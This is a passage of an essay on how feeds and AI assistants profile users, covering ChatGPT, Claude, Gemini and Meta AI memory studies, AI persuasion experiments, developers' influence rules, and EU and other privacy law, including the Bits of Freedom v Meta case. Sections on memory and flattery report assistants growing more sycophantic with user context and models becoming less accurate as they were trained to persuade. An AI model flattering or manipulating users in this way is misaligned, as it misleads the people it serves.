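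A label can also upset the person it describes, whether or not it is true. A user with health anxiety might be frightened to find a serious illness among her interests. Careful wording would help. Nora can confirm "You recently watched videos about divorce," but "You are interested in divorce" is a guess about her, and in the reviews of Instagram's lists, wrong guesses often came from what people had watched.

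The company could hide sensitive entries to avoid upsetting people, and Meta's system does check interests for sensitivity. But if the recommender kept using a hidden interest, Nora would be spared seeing the label but couldn't correct it.

Luria reports that companies also fear spammers and scammers would use information about a recommendation algorithm to reach more people. This is a better reason for keeping the ranking formula secret than for hiding Nora's profile from her, because a spammer learns little from the fact that the app has labeled one woman as interested in divorce. Facebook's advertising explanations, by contrast, could have helped a dishonest advertiser because they lacked detail.

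Users can also game a profile by listing interests they would like to have. Guo and colleagues compared recommended videos that matched interests users had added themselves with those users' other recommendations. Users liked 11.6% of the matching videos and 9.9% of the others, but they spent about 10% less time on each matching video and skipped slightly more of them within three seconds. The comparison wasn't randomized, and some of the matching videos may simply have been poor.

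The pattern would also make sense if people had listed interests they endorse more than they enjoy. Nora might add history documentaries to her list, "like" one because she approves of it, and stop watching after a minute. A company that judged her interests by viewing time would conclude that her entry was false and give it less weight, even though she had used the list to express a preference that her viewing record doesn't show.

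## AI assistants that remember their users

Nora's feed could only infer why she watched videos about divorce. She might tell an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, "My sister is leaving her husband. How long does a divorce take?" But if she types only the question, the assistant could save a note that she is considering divorce, which could affect its answers about money or holidays months later.

### How an assistant builds a picture of its user

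A language model writes each answer from the text it receives, so the simplest way to give it memory is to add text. When a user mentions that she is vegetarian, the software saves a sentence about it and gives the model that sentence in later conversations. ChatGPT has had these "saved memories" since April 2024.

An assistant can also search old conversations for passages relevant to a new question and add them to the text the model reads. Anthropic's assistant Claude does this for paying users and shows the search on the screen. Google's Gemini has offered something similar to free users since February 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026).

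ChatGPT's newer memory goes further. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that reads many conversations and keeps rewriting an account of the user. For example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to a statement that the user went. OpenAI tests whether the system carries useful facts forward, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date. The system could pass all three tests and still remember something the user would rather it had forgotten.

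Even without any of this, a model can use a person's wording and questions to infer traits she never states. These inferences exist only in the model's calculations during that conversation, so they don't appear on any list of memories.

### What ChatGPT saved about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who requested their records from OpenAI and donated them. The records of 65 of them contained 2,050 memory entries. To check whether users had asked ChatGPT to save something, the researchers searched the message that triggered each entry for expressions such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". They found such expressions in only 84 cases (4%). ChatGPT had saved the other 96% without a detected request.

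The search could have missed some requests, because the trigger words listed in the article are English and 30 of the 65 people mainly used other languages. It could also have counted messages that weren't requests, such as a question about how to save money.

Dash and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, classify the entries. It labeled 52% of them as psychological, such as those recording a user's loneliness or fear of failure, but this category also included ordinary wants and preferences. Of the psychological entries, 73% recorded a desire and 14% an emotion, so about 7% of all entries recorded an emotion.

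GPT-4o also found personal data in 28% of entries, and especially sensitive data, such as facts about health, in 7%. More than half of the participants had at least one of these sensitive entries, although OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT not to save such facts unless the user asked. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers only 74% of the time about personal data, compared with 93% about psychological content.

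Dash and colleagues conclude that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said. But this figure measures how many of a memory's words also appear anywhere in the user's history, and a long history will contain most common words. The overlap with just the message that triggered the memory was 47%.

A more informative test used GPT-4o to check whether each memory followed from the user's history. GPT-4o classified 77% of the memories as direct statements or paraphrases of what users had said, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. For instance, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana.

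The real error rate could be lower, since some unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't see. It could also be higher, because the history included earlier memories, so one mistaken memory could make the next look well supported. Users also care about more than accuracy. Nora might complain about her job once, late at night, and not want even an accurate record of it to influence the career advice she gets a year later.

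The researchers also built a tool that predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message and suggests a less revealing version. It would change "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to a general question about ways to quit. In a test with 36 messages, nearly all the new versions revealed less about the user, and the answers remained similar. But the user has to check every message, and she may want advice that fits her situation.

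Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same share of unrequested memories in a larger group. They examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and detected a request in 4.64% of them. Their search covered English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings, so requests missed because of their language are unlikely to explain much of the earlier result.

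Zaman and Hoque's findings about health are less convincing. They report health disclosures in 41% of the memory entries, but they also gave 82% of entries the lowest risk score, which they define as containing no personal health data. Most of the supposed health disclosures were details such as age, sex or occupation. They also argue that memory disproportionately keeps the riskiest information, but by their own scoring, 3.63% of memory entries were high-risk, compared with 3.62% of conversations.

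Their examples do illustrate a real problem. In one, ChatGPT saved a cough and an evening fever as facts about the user. The illness might last a week, but the note could stay until someone deleted it.

### What "without a request" says about consent

A person can consent to a memory without requesting it. She may have given the assistant general permission to take notes, or seen a notice that it had saved something and been happy to keep it. Another user may not know that the assistant saves anything. All these cases count as "without a request" in both studies.

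Zaman and Hoque go too far in treating the 95% figure as a contradiction of OpenAI's account, because OpenAI told users on its help page that ChatGPT might save useful details without their asking. A manager doesn't have to tell her secretary to write down each point in a meeting, as long as she knows that he takes notes. But OpenAI also told users that they were in control of what ChatGPT remembered, and some would reasonably have expected ChatGPT to ask first.

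General permission means less when the company has already switched memory on. Anthropic does this for individual accounts, and Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, an announcement for Canadian users, says that Gemini's use of past chats is on by default. The experiments on defaults give good reason to doubt that everyone who leaves such a setting on has decided to accept it. Notices help only if they appear, and when Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT themselves, it didn't always show one after saving a memory.

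A better study would show people their own entries and ask which ones they knew about, which they would have allowed and which they want to delete. If Nora had known about nearly all of hers and wanted to keep them, the lack of requests would matter little. Such a study may now be harder to do. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 ChatGPT no longer showed individual entries by default, and its data exports no longer seemed to include them.

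### What users can see and change

The companies' help pages describe quite different controls. The table lists the main ones for ChatGPT and Claude in the second half of 2026. For Gemini and Meta AI, it lists those in place as of March 2026, plus an incognito mode that Meta announced in May.

| | See | Correct | Switch off | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary, and sources below some answers | Edit the summary or tell ChatGPT what is wrong | Turn memory off, or start a temporary chat without personalization | Remove the memory and every chat, file or connected app containing the information |
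| Claude | A list of topics that can be opened and read | Edit a topic or ask Claude to change it | Pause memory, or use an incognito chat | Delete a topic or reset everything; deleting a chat leaves its memories in place |
| Gemini | Saved information; users can also ask whether an answer used past chats | Edit saved information | Turn personalization off for one chat, or disconnect apps | For facts from a connected app, delete the chats and disconnect the app |
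| Meta AI | A list of saved details | Tell Meta AI to forget a detail or remember a new one | Use an incognito chat | Delete details, though recent chats may still bring them up |

ChatGPT's controls require the most care. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the summary and the list of sources may each be incomplete. Users can switch back to the older list of separate memories where that option is available. The "Don't mention this again" button leaves the original information in place, so Nora might press it, stop seeing references to her sister's divorce, and wrongly assume that ChatGPT no longer has the information.

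Switching memory off also doesn't always keep chats out of memory permanently. If Nora turns ChatGPT's memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from old chats that she didn't delete. With Claude, conversations held while memory is paused stay out of memory afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

By default, Claude doesn't save information about sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics. If a user chooses to include these topics, a notice appears each time Claude saves something about one. Claude never saves certain facts, including criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks. The default suits someone who wants the assistant to remember her job but not her illnesses, though it depends on the software recognizing which topics are sensitive.

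Gemini has a "Try without personalization" button, which would be useful in a feed too. According to Google, a user who gets a personalized answer can select it and compare the two answers. Nora could then see how her profile had changed the answer, though only roughly, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Turning personalization off for a chat doesn't stop Gemini from using that chat to personalize other chats. To prevent that, she would need a temporary chat.

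Meta AI's list covers only part of the information Meta uses to personalize the assistant's answers. Meta explains that it also uses a person's age, gender and activity on its other products. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would also use people's conversations with its AI to choose the content and advertisements they see. According to the help pages, this depends on the region. Where it applies, a single conversation about Nora's sister could fill Nora's feed with divorce videos.

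Nora's sister might have her own objection, since she might never know that the conversation took place, while Nora could delete the memory. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* reports that Meta's revised policy also covers what other people tell its AI about a user.

People can avoid some of this by using Meta's incognito mode, which came to WhatsApp in 2026 (Chan, 2026, *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*). Meta says it can't read these conversations and doesn't save them. Users have to trust Meta about much of this, and TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) notes doubts about the mechanism meant to let outsiders check these claims.

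### A display of the model's own estimates

No memory setting stops a model from inferring a user's traits within a conversation, because the model has to read the conversation to answer. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), by Yida Chen and colleagues, describes a way to let users see and change some of these inferences.

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Chen and colleagues generated conversations in which the user had a known age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. They ran these through an open model, Llama 2, and trained simple classifiers to predict each trait from the activations. Their dashboard displayed the predictions beside the chat.

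If a user changed one of the traits, the software altered the activations directly:

new activations = old activations + s × v

Here v is a list of numbers that points towards the chosen trait, such as a higher level of education, and s sets the strength of the change. The model then continued its answer from the new activations.

Nineteen people tried the dashboard. They appreciated seeing the estimates, which helped them discover biased answers, and they felt more in control. Settings that do nothing can also make people feel in control, but users can test whether this dashboard works, for example by changing their estimated income, repeating a question about travel and seeing whether the recommendations change.

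That test matters because a classifier can find a trait in the activations that the model doesn't use. A different answer after the change suggests that the model does use the trait, although the change may also affect related traits. The dashboard covers only four traits, so it could show Nora's age and education correctly but not the model's impression that she is lonely.

### Whether personal information makes AI more persuasive

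Assistants mostly use information about their users to help with ordinary tasks. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT recommends equipment that fits a camera the user described in an earlier conversation. The same information could make an assistant better at changing people's minds, but experiments have produced conflicting results on how much better.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate an issue online with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without them, it was about as persuasive as people.

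*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller benefit from personalization. In experiments with almost 77,000 people, it added less than one percentage point to the change in people's attitudes. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when they were trained to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when they were instructed to use better methods of persuasion. These gains came largely from giving people more information, and the models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. In an earlier experiment, Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that political messages written for the individual were no more persuasive than GPT-4's best general messages.

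The larger study gives a more reliable estimate for political persuasion. Salvi and colleagues' main result compares GPT-4 with people, so it doesn't measure how much the personal facts added. Their structured debates may also have given personal facts more influence than they would have in an ordinary chat.

Deleting an assistant's memory would therefore give Nora little protection against a model trained to overwhelm her with doubtful claims. But the models in these experiments were given only a short list of facts or survey answers. An assistant that had talked with her for a year might have a record of what she fears and which arguments had worked on her before. The experiments don't show how persuasive such an assistant could be. Even an effect of less than one percentage point could matter if an assistant had a billion users. Benn and Lazar worry about this kind of group-level manipulation.

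### Memory and flattery

An assistant can also use what it knows about people to tell them what they want to hear, which researchers call "sycophancy". Shomik Jain and colleagues studied this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Models often agreed with users more readily when given this context, and summaries like those in an assistant's memory produced the largest increases. The effect varied considerably in size between models.

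After withdrawing an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI wrote that memory had made the flattery worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a general effect.

If memory does increase agreement, an assistant could reinforce Nora's approval of gossip much as her feed did. Whenever she wonders whether she watches too much gossip, the assistant might repeat back a defence of it that she once gave.

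### The developers' rules on influence

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to influence people with evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It also says that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing her, something has probably gone wrong. On dependence, the constitution's test is whether a person would endorse her reliance on Claude if she thought about it, which depends on her second-order preferences.

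The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more emphasis on whose aims the influence serves. The assistant must not steer users towards its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, by concealing relevant facts or by stressing only some points of view. It should also not flatter people, and the spec restricts its use for political manipulation of particular individuals or groups.

Suppose an assistant remembers that Nora feels lonely and so suggests a cookery class. Under OpenAI's rule, the suggestion seems fine if it serves her aims rather than the assistant's. Anthropic's test is also useful here, which is whether the assistant could comfortably tell her, "I suggested this because you said in March that you were lonely." If she would be upset to hear it, the assistant should reconsider, even if the class would do her good.

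Anthropic's test, like Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle, requires only a willingness to explain, so Nora might never hear the reason for the suggestion. A model could also be comfortable disclosing an influence that she would hate, since its training shapes what it treats as acceptable. A safer test is whether Nora would object, but the assistant may not know unless she has told it.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but training doesn't guarantee that the models will behave that way. The documents also mainly govern what the assistant does in conversation. A company could have an assistant that never manipulates anyone and still use what people tell it to choose which advertisements to show them.

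## Legal rights to see, refuse and undo personalization

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own rules on influence and can change them whenever they like. A legal right is something Nora can enforce against a company that would rather not comply. Few laws mention preferences about influence, but several let people find out what a company has inferred about them, refuse profiling or have data erased. The table lists the main ones, with their status in December 2026:

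| | What people can demand | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A copy of their data, corrections, erasure in some cases, an end to some profiling | Law, applied since 2018 |
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | A feed without profiling on the largest platforms | Law, fully applied since 2024 |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | A copy of their data, including inferences according to a 2022 opinion | Law since 2020; the opinion doesn't bind courts |
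| China's rules on algorithmic recommendation | An off switch, and deletion of the tags used to target them | Law since March 2022 |
| EU guidelines on protecting minors | A complete and permanent reset of a minor's feed | Guidance, 2025 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | A switch for features that encourage compulsive use | Proposal, November 2026 |

### Seeing what a company has inferred

Suppose Nora lives in Amsterdam and wants to know whether the video app still associates her with divorce. Under the GDPR, she can ask the company for a copy of her personal data and ask what it uses the data for, who has received it and how long it will be kept. The company normally has a month to answer.

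The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Nora's viewing record clearly qualifies. It is less obvious whether the company's conclusions about her qualify, and two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice support different answers.

In *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the memos in which officials had analysed their cases. The Court held that the facts about them in the memos were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check whether their data is accurate and lawfully processed, and that an applicant can't check a legal analysis in that way. A company could similarly argue that "interested in divorce" is its own analysis of Nora's viewing.

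In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. It said personal data can include opinions and assessments, provided they relate to the person by their content, purpose or effect. The divorce entry relates to Nora in all three ways, because it describes her, the app uses it to choose her videos, and it changes what she sees. *Nowak* is the later ruling and is closer to Nora's situation, so the entry very probably counts as personal data.

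The Court said in 2023 that a copy must be a "faithful and intelligible reproduction" of the data, which is also hard to provide for an embedding. Nora couldn't make sense of a printout of her several hundred numbers, and a summary in words might not be faithful to them, so it is unclear which of the two a company owes her.

The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2025 case, a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The choice of Nora's next gossip clip will rarely have a significant enough effect to be covered, although a thousand such choices together may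 affect her more than being refused a phone contract would.

In 2022 California's Attorney General issued a formal opinion that people's right to know what a business holds about them covers inferences the business made itself, even from public information, if it used them to build a profile. The business can keep a secret method confidential, but it normally has to disclose the inferences it produces. The statutory right to deletion is narrower. It covers only information the business collected from the consumer, so a Californian may be able to see an inference about herself but have no right to get it deleted.

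### Correcting a conclusion that predicts well

Suppose the company sends Nora her data and it lists an interest in divorce. The GDPR lets her have inaccurate data corrected, but the company may deny that the entry is inaccurate. In *Nowak*, the Court said that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. An exam script has to show what the candidate knew at the time, so he can't use this right to change his wrong answers afterwards. Nora's entry is meant to predict what she will watch. She watched videos about divorce for two weeks, so the entry may have been accurate for that purpose even though it suggests something false about her marriage.

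Nora would have a stronger case if the entry said "getting divorced". If the record is incomplete, she can also ask the company under the GDPR to add a statement of her own, for instance that she was watching on her sister's behalf. The GDPR doesn't specify how much weight a ranking system has to give that statement.

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a different remedy in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argue that European data protection law gives people weaker rights over inferences than over the data they supply. Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or could damage someone's reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before making one, a company would have to justify three things:

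- why this kind of data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is acceptable and relevant for the purpose or decision in question;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could challenge an inference afterwards if its justification was inadequate. The second requirement would help Nora most, since a company might struggle to explain why recommending videos requires guessing the state of her marriage.

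But the proposal isn't law, and it concerns the quality of an inference rather than whether the person minds it. If the app reliably inferred that Nora finds it hard to stop watching when she is tired, she might mind that more than the mistake about her marriage. The proposal also covers only important decisions, which could exclude most of what a feed does.

### Getting data erased

The GDPR's right to erasure applies only in certain cases. Nora can use it if she withdraws the consent the company relied on, if she successfully objects to the processing, if the company no longer needs the data, or if it was processing the data unlawfully. The company must also pass the request on to anyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This covers copies that a reset would leave in place, but it does little about trained models or new inferences.

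China's rules, which took effect in March 2022, come closer to what Nora wanted. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other departments issued them. Companies must let users select or delete the tags about their personal characteristics that the software uses to target recommendations, so Nora could delete "divorce" and keep the tags she likes. Companies must also offer either a version that doesn't target those characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off, which must take effect immediately.

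This right works well only if the tags determine the feed. The rules don't require deleted tags to stay deleted. They protect users against companies but not against the state. They also require companies to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", so a user who deletes all her tags will still get a feed that the government has helped to shape.

The EU guidelines that recommend lasting resets cover only minors. The European Commission published them in July 2025 to explain how platforms can meet their duty to protect children under the Digital Services Act. They are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies. They also recommend turning off autoplay and some other features by default for minors. The Commission later declined to require this for adults.

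### Refusing to be profiled

Erasure deals with data a company already has. To stop the company from profiling her in future, Nora can use the GDPR's right to object. This right is absolute for direct marketing, so if she objects to profiling for that purpose, the company must stop, whatever its reasons for continuing. She could use this right against targeted advertisements for divorce lawyers.

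Her rights over the feed itself depend on the company's legal ground for profiling her. If it relies on her consent, she can withdraw it. If it relies on its own "legitimate interests", she can object for reasons relating to her particular situation, and it must stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override hers. If it says it needs the profiling to fulfil its contract with her, the right to object doesn't apply.

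A company therefore has a reason to claim that a personalized feed is part of the contract. The Court of Justice made that claim harder to defend in 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. The court accepted that personalized content is useful to users but doubted that a social network needs it, since the company could offer an equivalent service without it.

The reference to a person's "particular situation" doesn't suit preferences about influence very well. Nora might be able to object because divorce videos upset her during a family crisis. But if she simply dislikes being studied, the company can reply that this isn't about her particular situation, because anyone might feel the same.

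Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), users of the largest platforms can refuse recommendations based on profiling without giving a reason. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that doesn't use profiling, such as a chronological feed of accounts the user follows. Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main criteria behind their recommendations. Platforms that offer several options must also let users choose and change them at any time, in the section of the site or app where the recommendations appear. Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or otherwise impair their free and informed choice.

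These provisions let Nora refuse profiling only as a whole. She can't use them to keep her cookery recommendations while refusing the secret experiments. Choosing a feed without profiling also doesn't by itself stop the company from recording what she watches and using that data for something else, which the GDPR still governs.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

The DSA doesn't say how long a user's choice must last. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organization, sued Meta over this in September 2025. It complained that Facebook and Instagram hid the non-profiled feed behind a logo and always opened with Meta's preferred feed, even for people who had chosen the other one. People who chose the non-profiled feed also lost direct access to features such as private messages. Fabbri explains in *Ineffective by design* that moving between sections of the app brought the profiled feed back.

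Bits of Freedom used summary proceedings, in which a judge can quickly order provisional measures, because a Dutch election was due on 29 October. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta was breaking the DSA and gave it two weeks to make two changes (Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2026). First, if a user chose a feed without profiling, Meta had to keep that choice when she moved to another section or closed and reopened the app. Second, Meta had to make the choice directly and easily accessible on Facebook's home page, on the home page of Instagram's Android app, and in both services' short-video sections. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

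The judge's reasoning about the first change is close to the argument from autonomy. Selecting a feed without profiling takes a deliberate action, and the judge didn't find it plausible that users mean to reverse that choice when they tap on another section. According to the passages Fabbri quotes, making users choose again at every visit "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy". The judge therefore found the design contrary to Article 25 and to the purpose of Articles 27 and 38.

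This ruling limits what a company may infer from behaviour. Meta's apps in effect treated ordinary navigation as withdrawing an explicit instruction, much as a feed does when it lets a few views outweigh a request for fewer disaster videos. The judge considered only the choice between whole feeds, so the ruling doesn't require Meta to make requests about single topics last. But the same reasoning would support such a requirement, because Nora doesn't deliberately cancel her request by watching a clip the app showed her.

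Meta argued that any order should end with the election, when the urgency would pass. It also argued that it couldn't comply in two weeks because the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri sees the two arguments together as a sign that Meta did not intend to comply. That may be too harsh, since lawyers often make fallback arguments in case others fail. Still, Meta later made the changes in about three months, half its lowest estimate.

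The delay defeated the original purpose of the case. On 28 October, the day before the election, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year. Meta introduced the new design for Dutch users on 6 January 2026. It held the changes back from about 4% of users until mid-March, saying it was still fixing technical problems. If Meta chose those users at random, it could compare them with everyone else to learn how many more people stay with a feed without profiling when the app remembers their choice.

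Meta appealed but withdrew several of its objections before the hearing in January. In that appeal it no longer disputed that it had broken the DSA, though it said it still disagreed with the finding and would contest it in full proceedings. On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million. Under the old limit the penalty would have stopped growing after 50 days, which the court considered too weak an incentive for a company of Meta's size. Bits of Freedom had asked for a limit of €100 million.

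Bits of Freedom also argued, unsuccessfully, that many people don't realize the small "v" beside "For You" on Instagram opens a menu with the other feed. The court found it plausible enough that users recognize the symbol as a downward arrow, since it is common in other software. Nobody seems to have shown the court a user test, which could have settled the matter better than the judges' impression.

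The court also did not rule on the complaint that people lose features when they choose the feed without profiling, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to it. How much less convenient a company may make that feed therefore remains undecided. If Nora would lose easy access to her messages by switching, her decision to stay with the profiled feed is weak evidence that she accepts profiling.

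In May 2026 Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but won't reassess the facts. The case was still pending when Fabbri wrote about it in the second half of 2026. A ruling for Bits of Freedom could influence how courts elsewhere in the EU interpret Articles 27 and 38. If Meta wins, it might be able to give Dutch users the same design as other Europeans, who have had no such order.

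Meta has said that the European Commission and other EU-level regulators should decide the issue, not national courts. Fabbri thinks this argument is legally wrong but gives fair reason to ask why the Commission has not yet explained what Article 27 requires. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research on, among other things, how often people switch to a feed without profiling, so it evidently lacked good figures on whether people use their Article 38 right.

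### The off switch in the Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would cover far more companies. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and apply directly in every member state. The day after the proposal was published, neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, had taken a position, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). If they adopt it as written, it will apply twelve months after it enters into force.

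Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the proposals for the EU KIDS Act, from September, and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let people turn off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or can reasonably be expected to do so (Stanciuc (2026) describes the duty similarly in *Digital Fairness Act*). The examples in Article 17 include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for using a service many days in a row, and some interactions with AI.

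Another provision may matter more to Nora. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law protects such decisions from unfair influence, so with this clarification it could protect Nora from a trick that keeps her watching, even if she hasn't bought anything.

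The proposal would also prohibit all traders from using interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Article 25 of the DSA has a similar rule, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that existing consumer and data protection law covers. The proposal would ban ten practices in all circumstances, including fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to get people to reverse a decision. The last of these could include an app asking Nora every evening whether she wanted autoplay back.

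It is less clear whether she could use Article 17 to switch off personalization itself. In preliminary findings against Meta under the DSA in July 2026, the Commission listed highly personalized recommendations among the features that feed an urge to keep scrolling. If it took the same view of Article 17, the switch might have to cover the ranking as well as autoplay. Even then, the article would cover personalization only because of its link with compulsive use, so an app that secretly tested clips on Nora without making her watch any longer would probably fall outside it.

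The new rules on vulnerable consumers may not help her much either. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. But the text sets a high standard, referring to a "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, replies that people become vulnerable online for ordinary reasons such as exhaustion or loneliness, which companies can detect and adapt to. Being tired at two in the morning would hardly count as grave, though that may be when Nora is easiest for the app to influence.

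The proposal is also narrow on advertising. It would ban advertisements based on profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the profile uses especially sensitive data, such as health data. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a wider ban that also covered advertisements exploiting people's vulnerabilities in general, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. An advertiser could probably still target an adult because she felt insecure, unless another rule prevented it.

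### Who should have to act

The Commission considered making companies turn off attention-maximizing features by default for everyone. It rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and people's experience of the services. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, thinks the Commission chose wrongly. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had called for such features to be off by default.

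When the Commission proposed the DSA, the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent EU authority, recommended that recommender systems should not use profiling by default. The legislators instead required large platforms to offer an option without profiling, but let them make the profiled one the default. The Supervisor's rule would have prevented the reversion that Bits of Freedom complained of, because there would have been no profiled default to revert to.

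Part of the case for the off switch is that it respects different preferences. The consumer protection commissioner, Michael McGrath, described the proposal's aim as "more choice and control for consumers" (as quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026)). Some people like autoplay, for instance to listen to videos while cooking. If the law turned it off by default, those who never look at settings might not get it back. A legal default is also an influence, and people could reasonably resent a government choosing it for them.

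Many companies opposed new rules. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital fairness* (2025), a response from the technology industry's trade association, argued that existing law already covers addictive features and that authorities should enforce it. Apple, Google and TikTok made similar submissions, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The companies have a point that existing law covers some of these features, since the Commission used the DSA against Meta's design. But Bits of Freedom had to sue just to get a menu to save people's choices, so general principles evidently leave companies a lot of discretion.

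Domínguez de Olazábal replies to the Commission that people can enjoy a service without wanting its owner to keep testing how to hold their attention. She also cites the Commission's public consultation, where 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. But the law firm Slaughter and May reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that 70% of respondents favoured new binding rules on addictive design. If the 58% refers to that group, only about 41% of all respondents asked for an opt-in. People who answer such consultations also tend to have strong views, so neither 58% nor 41% is a good estimate of how many Europeans want one.

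Her warning about cookie banners is more persuasive, but it counts against both sides. She fears that companies will turn the off switch into another series of confusing settings and repeated choices, and that people will then blame the law. Cookie banners, however, exist because companies want consent and the rules require them to ask for it before storing most tracking cookies. An off-by-default rule for autoplay would give companies the same reason to ask, while an off switch gives them a reason not to mention it and to make it hard to find.

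An opt-in rule would therefore need protection against pestering, and the proposal already includes some. Besides the ban on repeated attempts to reverse a decision, Article 29 prohibits any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. On the related problem of tracking, *Digital Fairness in the EU*, by the American digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, proposes that the law recognize automatic signals from browsers and phones that refuse tracking on the user's behalf. Nora would express her preference once, and it would be unfair for a company to override it with a banner. A similar signal for addictive features would reduce users' work under either default.

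The experiments on defaults suggest that many people will keep whichever setting the law chooses, even if companies clearly explain it. So it matters which wrong default is easier to notice and correct. If autoplay is off and Nora would like it, she notices when a video ends and can turn it on. If it is on and she would rather not have it, she may just find that it is late and not think about the setting. The people most affected are also those who find it hardest to stop, and a switch helps them least. For autoplay and similar features, this favours EDRi's position.

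Personalization is different, because a feed that uses no data about Nora might be so dull that she would accept any personalization to improve it. For people who want recommendations but object to some of the data behind them, requiring the app to ask, with neither answer preselected, would be better than either default. The app would then have to keep their answer in place, as the Dutch courts required.

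Rules for children are more likely to require that features be off by default. The Digital Fairness Act would disable virtual currencies in games for minors unless a parent approved them. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, requires a parent's consent before a platform gives a minor an "addictive feed", roughly one that selects posts using information about the user or her device. It exempts posts the user has expressly asked for, including those by people she subscribes to. The law thus distinguishes feeds that adapt silently from feeds the user adjusts herself, which few rules for adults do.

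Australia published a draft bill in September 2026 that raises the same issue, and news reports disagree on whether users would have to opt in or opt out. The two are easy to confuse in a headline because a company can describe either one as giving people a choice.

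## Building limits on influence into the optimization

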